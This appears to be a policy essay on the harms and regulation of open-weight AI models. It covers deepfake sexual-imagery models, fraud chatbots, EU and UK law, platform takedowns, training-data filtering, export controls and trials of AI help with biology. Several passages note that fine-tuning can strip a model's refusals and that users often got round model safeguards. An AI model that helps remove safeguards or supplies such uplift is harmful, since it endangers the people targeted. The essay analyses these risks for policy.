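The best-documented harm from modified models is sexual imagery of people who never agreed to it. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted the models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", nearly all of which were for making realistic pictures of a particular person. The first appeared in November 2022, and by the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with almost 15 million downloads in total. In a separate sample of 2,083 such models from Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Some of the targets were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

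These figures do not measure how many sexual images people made, since one download might lead to thousands of images or none. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid those tags.

A fairly small group uploaded the celebrity models. Hawkins and colleagues found 2,804 accounts, about half of which had shared only one such model, while one account had shared 975. Money does not explain much of the uploading, since tips for all the celebrity models came to about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model.

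To study demand, AI Forensics, the European non-profit where Bouchaud and Semenzin did their research, put its own image-editing tools on Hugging Face for a week. It recorded what visitors asked for and returned an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the photograph. About 50 requests concerned a child. An AI model sorted the requests, with some checking by hand, and the researchers could not tell how many photographs showed real people.

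They also tested the models behind nine prominent image-editing Spaces on a computer-generated picture of a woman, and seven removed her clothes when asked. This is evidence more about hosted tools than about fine-tuning, since some of those models may have been unmodified.

Public figures are frequent targets of sexual deepfakes, though headline numbers can mislead. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated sexual images online at the time. Most of the others appeared on pages that advertised an undressing tool beside their biography, or in leftover search results.

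### Fraud and catastrophic misuse

AI-assisted fraud is also common, but it is harder to attribute to modified models. In 2023 a seller on criminal forums offered WormGPT, a chatbot for writing scam e-mails, which he said he had built on an older open model. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer services with the same name and found that one ran on Grok, a commercial model from Elon Musk's xAI, and the other on an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. A fraudster who can get a commercial chatbot to write scam e-mails has little need to train a model, and a victim cannot tell which model wrote the e-mail.

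*Beyond the Binary* stated in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and no case has become public since in which a modified model helped somebody kill on a mass scale. This is only mildly reassuring, because the most capable open models are just months old. Misuse of open models can also be harder to trace. The developer of a closed model can search its logs after an attack, but if the attacker ran an open model at home, the only record may be on his own computer.

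### When a modifier takes on a developer's duties

In 2023 Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, warned in *Grassroots innovation in open models* that a draft of the EU's AI Act would treat a fine-tuned improvement to an existing model exactly like a powerful new base model. If that provision had survived, a hobbyist sharing one evening's work might have had to complete the same paperwork as a large laboratory.

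The final rules mostly avoid this. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification.

Hobbyists will not come close to the one-third threshold. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24, which would take the home graphics card in the SB 1047 example about 1,000 years. The guidelines do not normally count a model as general-purpose if it took less than 10^23 operations to train, and even a third of that would take the same card more than ten years.

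The test is easy to apply and exempts people who could never manage the paperwork. But it measures effort rather than danger. Removing a safeguard can take very little effort, so the test exempts the modifications that most worry governments along with the harmless ones.

A different rule covers "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Anyone who substantially modifies one can become its legally responsible provider, however little computing power the change required. Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, calls this the most common way for businesses to take on a provider's legal duties unexpectedly, though the rule should rarely affect hobbyists.

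### Europe's ban and Britain's offence

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems that produce one narrow class of output. The ban covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and child sexual abuse material. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), supplying such a system is illegal in two cases:

- the system is meant to produce this material; or
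- its design makes such output foreseeable and repeatable without significant technical modification, and the supplier has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

Using a system is illegal only if the user is trying to make the banned material. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, an international association of hotlines for reporting child abuse images, stresses that the rule does not ban all image generators. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

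The words "without significant technical modification" probably protect an open-weight developer whose model produces banned images only after a stranger has retrained it, but not the stranger. However, the ban applies to AI "systems", and a file of weights may not be one until somebody builds software around it. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article on a Swedish internet-freedom site, concludes that someone who modifies a model and supplies a finished undressing tool can fall under the ban, but that it is not obvious whether someone who only shares the weights does. The Commission could settle the point in its guidelines, which are in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

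It is also unclear whether the ban applies to private individuals. Alexandersson writes that it does, but the ban forbids use by a "deployer", and the AI Act's definition of that word excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes such images privately may therefore face more legal risk from national criminal law, which the ban leaves in place.

In *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Stan (2026) relayed the criticism that a ban aimed at apps would miss tools on model-sharing sites. The first day of enforcement did little to address this. Officials sent requests for information to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Starting there is sensible because most people find these apps through a store. But Shultz and colleagues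 found that most of the harm is on small sites, often offshore, while the strongest European duties apply only to the largest platforms. They want the ban to cover misuse of open-weight models explicitly.

Britain's approach avoids the argument over what counts as a system. In February 2025 the government announced an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison, and put it in the Crime and Policing Bill. Because the offence includes possession, it applies to someone who keeps a model modified for this purpose on a home computer and never shares it. In June 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a similar directive covering AI systems designed or adapted to produce this material, though it still needed formal adoption and then national laws to implement it.

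These rules are much easier to defend than a general restriction on fine-tuning, because they hardly affect hobbyists who fine-tune models for other purposes, and there is no plausible innocent reason to own the tools that Britain's offence covers. Finding offenders is difficult because police cannot see what is on a private computer without a reason to search it.

### What platforms removed, and where it went

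Platforms can check models before anyone downloads them. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on either site for making photorealistic pictures of children. Civitai's rules on depicting adults were much looser. They covered the sample pictures on a model's page rather than the model itself, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest samples.

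In May 2025 Civitai lost its card processor and then banned all models of real people, saying its new payment partners required it. Payment companies got these models removed from the site within days, after governments had discussed them for two years.

Many of the models reappeared on Hugging Face, which in July 2025 was hosting more than 5,000 models of real people that had previously been on Civitai, according to the news site 404 Media. Hawkins and colleagues had found 197 deepfake models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024. They had searched only for popular versions of two base models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the narrower search can't explain the whole increase, and some models had clearly moved from Civitai. The 5,000 are only about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The rest may have disappeared, or moved to private groups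 and smaller sites that nobody has surveyed.

Nobody seems to have measured downloads before and after the ban, which would be the best guide to whether harm fell. The booter takedowns suggest that harm probably fell for a time, because casual users often give up when a popular site closes, though the uploader with 975 models is less likely to have given up.

Withdrawing a popular base model achieves less. In August 2024 the American company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page without giving a reason. Other users uploaded a copy, and within months the model was getting more than 3 million downloads a month.

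The pressure has since moved to Hugging Face, whose policy forbids sexual content made without consent. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models on the site made explicitly to generate pornographic images of female celebrities. On 30 July 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to the company's chief executive to ask how many such tools it had found and removed. In the letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she noted that Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards but said it could not filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

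A week later AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can undress people. Bouchaud and Faddoul explain in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (2026) that such a test must check whether the person in the original photograph is still recognisable, since explicit output alone may be lawful. The prototype suggests that Hugging Face could find the worst tools itself instead of waiting for complaints. It does not refute the company's claim, because testing a tool once is much easier than monitoring everything its users do. Such testing would not help with models that people download and run at home.

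### What developers can leave out

A developer can also limit what fine-tuners have to work with by removing material from the training data. A model trained to refuse a request may still contain the information needed to answer it, so someone who undoes the refusal gets that information too. If the information was never in the training data, the fine-tuner has to supply it. In August 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that small models trained without certain biological information were much harder to retrain to use it. The models could still use such information when a user supplied it.

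The largest recent example is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in early November 2026. Moonshot said it had removed cyberattack material from the training so that the release would not push the limits of what open models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%.

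The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3 had solved only 33.3% of the same tasks. The filtering cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so anyone who downloaded the new model still got a far better hacking tool. Its effect was probably limited partly because finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing good software, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering may work better where dangerous knowledge is more specialised, as in some parts of biology.

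Filtering by one company also does little if people can get an unfiltered model elsewhere. In November 2022 Stability AI removed most nudity from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Many hobbyists disliked the result and stayed with version 1.5, which is partly why 1.5 was still so popular when Runway deleted it. Moonshot has the same problem, because DeepSeek's competing open model, V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks by DeepSeek's own count.

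Governments may eventually require what Moonshot did by choice. The EU's regulation lists data cleaning among the safeguards that a supplier of image tools could use. In its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity that tracks child abuse images, says it wants governments to set clear standards for building safety into models before release. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI and restricting exports of automated tools for finding software flaws, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. It is unclear how China would apply such rules to weights that anyone can download.

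## Which earlier case open-weight AI resembles

The debate over open-weight AI is mostly about whether a government should act before a model's weights become public, and what it can still do afterwards. Moonshot could leave cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it still controlled the only copy. The earlier cases suggest different answers. PGP spread abroad soon after its release, while nobody outside a government is known to have built a nuclear weapon.

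### Where a government could act

MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, calls banning open models just for being open "a terrible idea". He wants the government to test open and closed models alike and outlaw the ones that fail. He argues that this could be enforced even though files are easy to copy, because people must still get them from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He accepts that outlawing the failed models would drive them underground, but thinks ordinary companies and users would then find them as unattractive as anything else on the dark web.

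He compares this to bans on guns, copyright infringement and child pornography, which governments enforce even though some people ignore them. Like the booter takedowns, those bans do some good whenever they reduce the number of offences. A ban that deters only ordinary users does much less to prevent a catastrophe. His point about servers is stronger, since even a determined user may need to rent computers for a very large model.

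Stout draws the opposite conclusion from the ease of copying. He wants governments to focus on companies that sell access to models, because they can see new accounts, payments and suspicious patterns of queries, and can stop abuse more cheaply than anyone else. He also values open models as a defence, because billions of devices need protection from phishing and intrusion, and few of their owners will pay $200 a month for a closed model. But his approach does not reach someone who runs a modified model at home, because no company is monitoring its use.

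In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The order was clumsy, since it also cut off lawful American customers, but it took effect. No order could have switched off the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts the episode and argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but "only at the right chokepoints".

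Chips are the obvious place to restrict AI development. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours tough export controls, argues that restricting chips, advanced memory and networking equipment delays and degrades China's ability to train frontier AI. Stout calls the chip controls expensive speed bumps that have pushed Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. Both could be right, because a control can slow a developer this year and strengthen its domestic suppliers over ten years. If the White House was correct that Moonshot used Nvidia servers in Thailand, the controls had gaps, but Moonshot still wanted American chips enough to get around them.

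*Beyond the Binary*, by Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel, proposes that a model's openness should depend on how safe it has been shown to be. Anyone could still download most models. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers would receive its weights, much as UK Biobank vets scientists before sharing medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. The paper accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these kinds of access.

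The first LLaMA weights leaked soon after their release to approved researchers, which is a poor precedent for verified downloads. If 1,000 approved researchers each had a 0.5% chance of leaking a file, through malice or bad security, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99% (1 − 0.995^1,000). Sandboxes are safer because the developer keeps the file, but a model that people can use only in a sandbox is no longer open-weight in any useful sense.

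### Waiting for the first attack

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI risk, would leave open weights unrestricted for now. He argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after them. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and he notes that most past bioterrorists killed nobody. The first AI-assisted attack would therefore probably kill a few people, and the government would then "go into panic mode and ban everything". He also values open weights as the only kind of AI that can truly belong to its user.

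Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a small attack may not come in time to serve as a warning. Past attacks give a rough idea of the odds. Binder's database contains 28 biological attacks in the 35 years to 2024, or 0.8 a year. If attacks continued at random at that rate, the chance of at least one would be 55% within a year and 91% within three. But to serve as a warning, an attack has to visibly involve AI. If a quarter of the attacks did, the chances would fall to 18% and 45%.

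Alexander expects attacks to become more frequent as AI improves, and thinks large-scale hacking will alarm people first. He may be right, but someone who used an open model at home might leave no evidence that AI was involved. Governments may also react more slowly than he expects. He says the July break-in at Hugging Face fits his theory, but by early December Congress had several bills before it and had enacted none of them.

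A ban imposed after an attack would also be less effective, because it could stop the next release but could not recall the model the attacker had used. Governments in a panic can choose poor targets, too. After the September 11 attacks, Congress required more permits for hobby rocket motors, although the hijackers had not used them.

### Five properties compared

Differences in five properties explain much of why controls worked better on some technologies than on others.

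| Case | Can people copy the dangerous thing? | Scarce physical input | Tacit knowledge needed | Who creates the capability | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | No, only the plans | None for small rockets | Considerable | Amateurs for small rockets, governments for missiles | Factory-made motors |
| Nuclear weapons | No, only the designs | Fissile material | A great deal | Governments | Documents, or hobby fusion |
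| Encryption | Yes | None | Almost none to use it | Academics and small groups of programmers | Clipper, which buyers rejected |
| Home biology | Partly | Synthetic DNA, to some extent | A great deal, perhaps falling | Universities, companies and government laboratories | Harmless kits and shared laboratories |
| Open-weight AI | Yes, after release | Advanced chips, mainly for training | Little to run a model, more for physical misuse | A few large companies | Filtered models and monitored services |

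Once released, an open-weight model is as hard to recall as PGP, but developing a leading one is more like running a nuclear programme. Only a few organisations can do it, and they need expensive hardware that officials can track to some extent. The resemblance is loose because fissile material has few ordinary uses, while businesses everywhere want advanced chips. A government that builds a bomb also keeps it, whereas a company that publishes a model gives everyone else the finished product.

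Open-weight AI differs from PGP in how much damage a failure could do, since PGP could not kill anyone. Someone who wanted to use AI for a biological attack would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so the obstacles that stopped earlier attackers would still matter. A cyberattack needs no laboratory, and AI agents can do much of the work, so the model file comes much closer to being all an attacker needs.

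Encryption is therefore the best guide to what governments can do about files already in circulation, and nuclear materials to what they can do before a release. Home biology is the better guide to how much physical harm a file could add. Rocketry is a poor match for AI, except that it shows what a safer product can achieve.

### Training costs, running costs and the lag

Hobbyists can modify a leading model but cannot afford to train one. The computers needed for training are also concentrated in a few countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%.

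Running a finished model costs far less, and the price keeps falling. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But the largest open models, such as Kimi K3, are still far too big for a home computer.

MacCarthy is therefore right that most people who want to run the strongest open model need somebody else's servers. But if costs keep falling, much cheaper machines will run equally capable models within a few years, so hardware can limit access to any given level of ability only temporarily.

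Open models also catch up quickly. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Alexander uses an overall figure of about six months. These estimates rest on different tests, and none directly measures how much a model would help someone planning a catastrophe.

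Defenders gain some time during the lag because only companies that can refuse requests and keep logs offer the newest abilities. Six months is long enough for a software company to find and fix many flaws, though not for every hospital to install the fixes. Three months would do little for biological defence, since the new American rules on DNA orders, for example, will take most of a year to take full effect.

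The lag also limits what one country can achieve by blocking its own open models. Raschka estimated that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed ones. If the United States had blocked Ergo and every other American open model, the strongest model anyone could download in early December would still have been Moonshot's.

### What novices can do with AI's help

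Aum Shinrikyo's biologists failed partly because they lacked tacit knowledge, so it matters whether AI can supply it. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts at solving laboratory problems in their own specialties. But answering questions correctly doesn't show that a model can help a novice do the laboratory work.

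The largest public laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to complete tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers, so the test was closer to using an open model than a test with ordinary chatbots would have been.

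Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The people with AI got further on average, and a later statistical analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. In the invented scene with ten harmful members, that multiplier would raise expected attacks from 0.040 to 0.053 a year, with a range of 0.028 to 0.094.

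AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The experiment was only partly randomised. Ten people did all the written tests, alternating between working with AI and without it.

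Almost 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so an attacker in mid-2025 would have gained little by switching to an open model. That may have changed, since Alexander complains about how readily the newer Claude Fable refuses biology questions. As closed models become stricter, an equally capable open model adds more to the danger.

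Both studies used models from mid-2025, which the best open models have since surpassed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the transcripts from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Some of what looked like missing tacit knowledge was therefore bad instruction, which better models can correct.

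The biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped produce that reanalysis, and some of its scientists make a stronger claim. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They are right that nobody should rely on inexperience alone. Still, more than nine in ten of the trial's novices failed, even with a laboratory, unlimited attempts and no need to hide. An attacker would also have to find or build a laboratory without attracting attention.

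AI may help people with some training more than it helps novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Most of the home biologists who answered Eireiner's survey had this background.

Automation could eventually reduce the need for hands-on skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests written in plain language into experiments. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed its equipment, and the work did not test whether a novice could do anything dangerous there.

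Greater skill may not raise the risk proportionally, because an attacker faces other obstacles. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement among novices in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Even a doubling would be serious, though the figure is a judgement rather than a measurement.

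### Whether a safer model would satisfy hobbyists

Factory-made rocket motors succeeded because most teenagers preferred them. Users have had mixed reactions to filtered models. Many hobbyists rejected the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had also filtered, led the open models in Raschka's comparison a month after its weights came out. Most people have no use for the cyberattack material that Moonshot left out, so they gave up little by choosing Kimi.

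As with rocket motors, a safer product mainly changes what harmless users do. Filtering could still reduce the danger if every leading open developer did it, because unfiltered models would gradually fall behind. Hobbyists would not have to follow any new rules.

### Whether restrictions move people out of sight

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, predicts that restricting open weights would push users towards informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled chips. He expects this mainly where governments offer no supervised alternative. He thinks more people would stay where somebody could audit their work if governments subsidised access to monitored cloud services.

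His evidence is indirect. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that some buyers evade controls, but not how many others gave up. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools, but using a chatbot against office rules is very different from joining an underground scene.

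Neither example involves restricted weights. Civitai's removal of its models of real people is more relevant, but nobody has established where most of those models went. Gomes's prediction is plausible but untested.

Stout cites a more careful study of a different kind of control. Ernest Liu, Yingyi Liu, Alexey Makarin and Xuan Wen examined the 2007 "China Rule", which tightened American controls on exports to China with possible military uses. According to Stout, Chinese imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, and the affected Chinese companies and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies.

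That is good evidence that a control can delay a rival while encouraging it to develop substitutes, although more patents do not always mean better products. It is more relevant to Moonshot than to hobbyists. A company with customers and engineers can respond to a chip shortage by designing around it. A hobbyist who can't get a new model can't train one himself, but he can keep using an old model or download a foreign one. He wouldn't need to hide to do either unless the government also made possession illegal.

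Gomes would build safeguards into the hardware instead, using chips that let an outside party verify what kind of work they are doing. He acknowledges problems with older equipment and civil liberties. Existing home graphics cards would keep working without such checks for years, and many people would object to a computer that reported on its owner.

### Whether weights are speech

American courts have not decided whether the First Amendment protects model weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because Congress can write a fair procedure without guessing how the courts will rule.

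A law on model releases could meet the majority's objections in Bernstein's encryption case by stating which dangers justify a refusal, requiring an answer within weeks and giving the developer a quick hearing before a judge. These protections would also help stop officials from refusing a release for reasons unrelated to safety, such as dislike of the developer.

If a developer sued anyway, the government might well win, because weights resemble Karn's floppy disk more than his book. A rule limited to models that fail tests for catastrophic capability would be much more likely than a ban on all Chinese models to meet the standard in Junger's case.

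Delay does more damage to an open AI model than it did to a magazine article. *The Progressive* waited more than six months to publish Morland's article, and people still wanted to read it. An open model held back that long could lose most of its value to a newer competitor, so a slow review would work as a ban even if the developer eventually won. A short review deadline with a fast appeal would avoid this, but the government would need enough qualified testers to meet the deadline.

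### New releases and files already in circulation

Stopping a large developer from publishing a new model is very different from suppressing people who already have an old one. A new release involves a few known companies, and officials can act before any copies exist. Hobbyists don't get the new model, but they keep their existing models, their clubs and their reasons to talk to the authorities. In the formula for expected attacks, a restriction on releases can lower the chance that an attack succeeds without affecting the chance that somebody reports a plot.

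Such a decision needs a good test, and the usual one, which compares a new model with an existing one, can miss risk that builds up over several releases. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial, run before release, of whether the American company's Beam model or Kimi K3 gave novices more help in planning a biological attack. The trial was too small to be statistically significant and involved no laboratory work. A larger trial of the same kind would still measure only the step from one model to the next. If each of five successive models gave 20% more help than its predecessor, each step might look acceptable, but together they would multiply the help by about 2.5. Evaluators also need a fixed baseline, such as what a novice can do without AI.

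Restricting releases also has drawbacks. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. The first concern is justified because small developers would struggle to pay for extensive tests, but exempting models well below the frontier would help. The second limits how much restrictions can be expected to achieve, though stopping only unsophisticated attackers would still be worthwhile.

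Acting against people who already hold a file is harder to justify. Officials could order hosting platforms to remove a dangerous model and cloud companies not to run it, as MacCarthy proposes. That would make the model harder to find and, while it remained too large for home computers, harder to use. But copies can reappear, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A ban on possession would go further, but it would give everyone who kept a copy a reason to hide it, including people who only used it to write stories. Those hobbyists would then hesitate to report someone who was using it to plan a murder.

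Britain's offence of possessing AI tools designed to make child abuse images avoids most of this problem. But a leading general-purpose model has many lawful uses, and most people who downloaded it will have done nothing wrong.

Foreign releases remain the weakest part of any national policy. MacCarthy would require companies to comply with American safety rules in order to sell in the American market, and would use that requirement as leverage in talks with China. This might work better than expected for models that are free to download. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving away the weights and selling the products and services around them. A company that wants to sell those services to Americans could lose that business by ignoring the rules, even if it earns nothing from the hobbyists who download its files.
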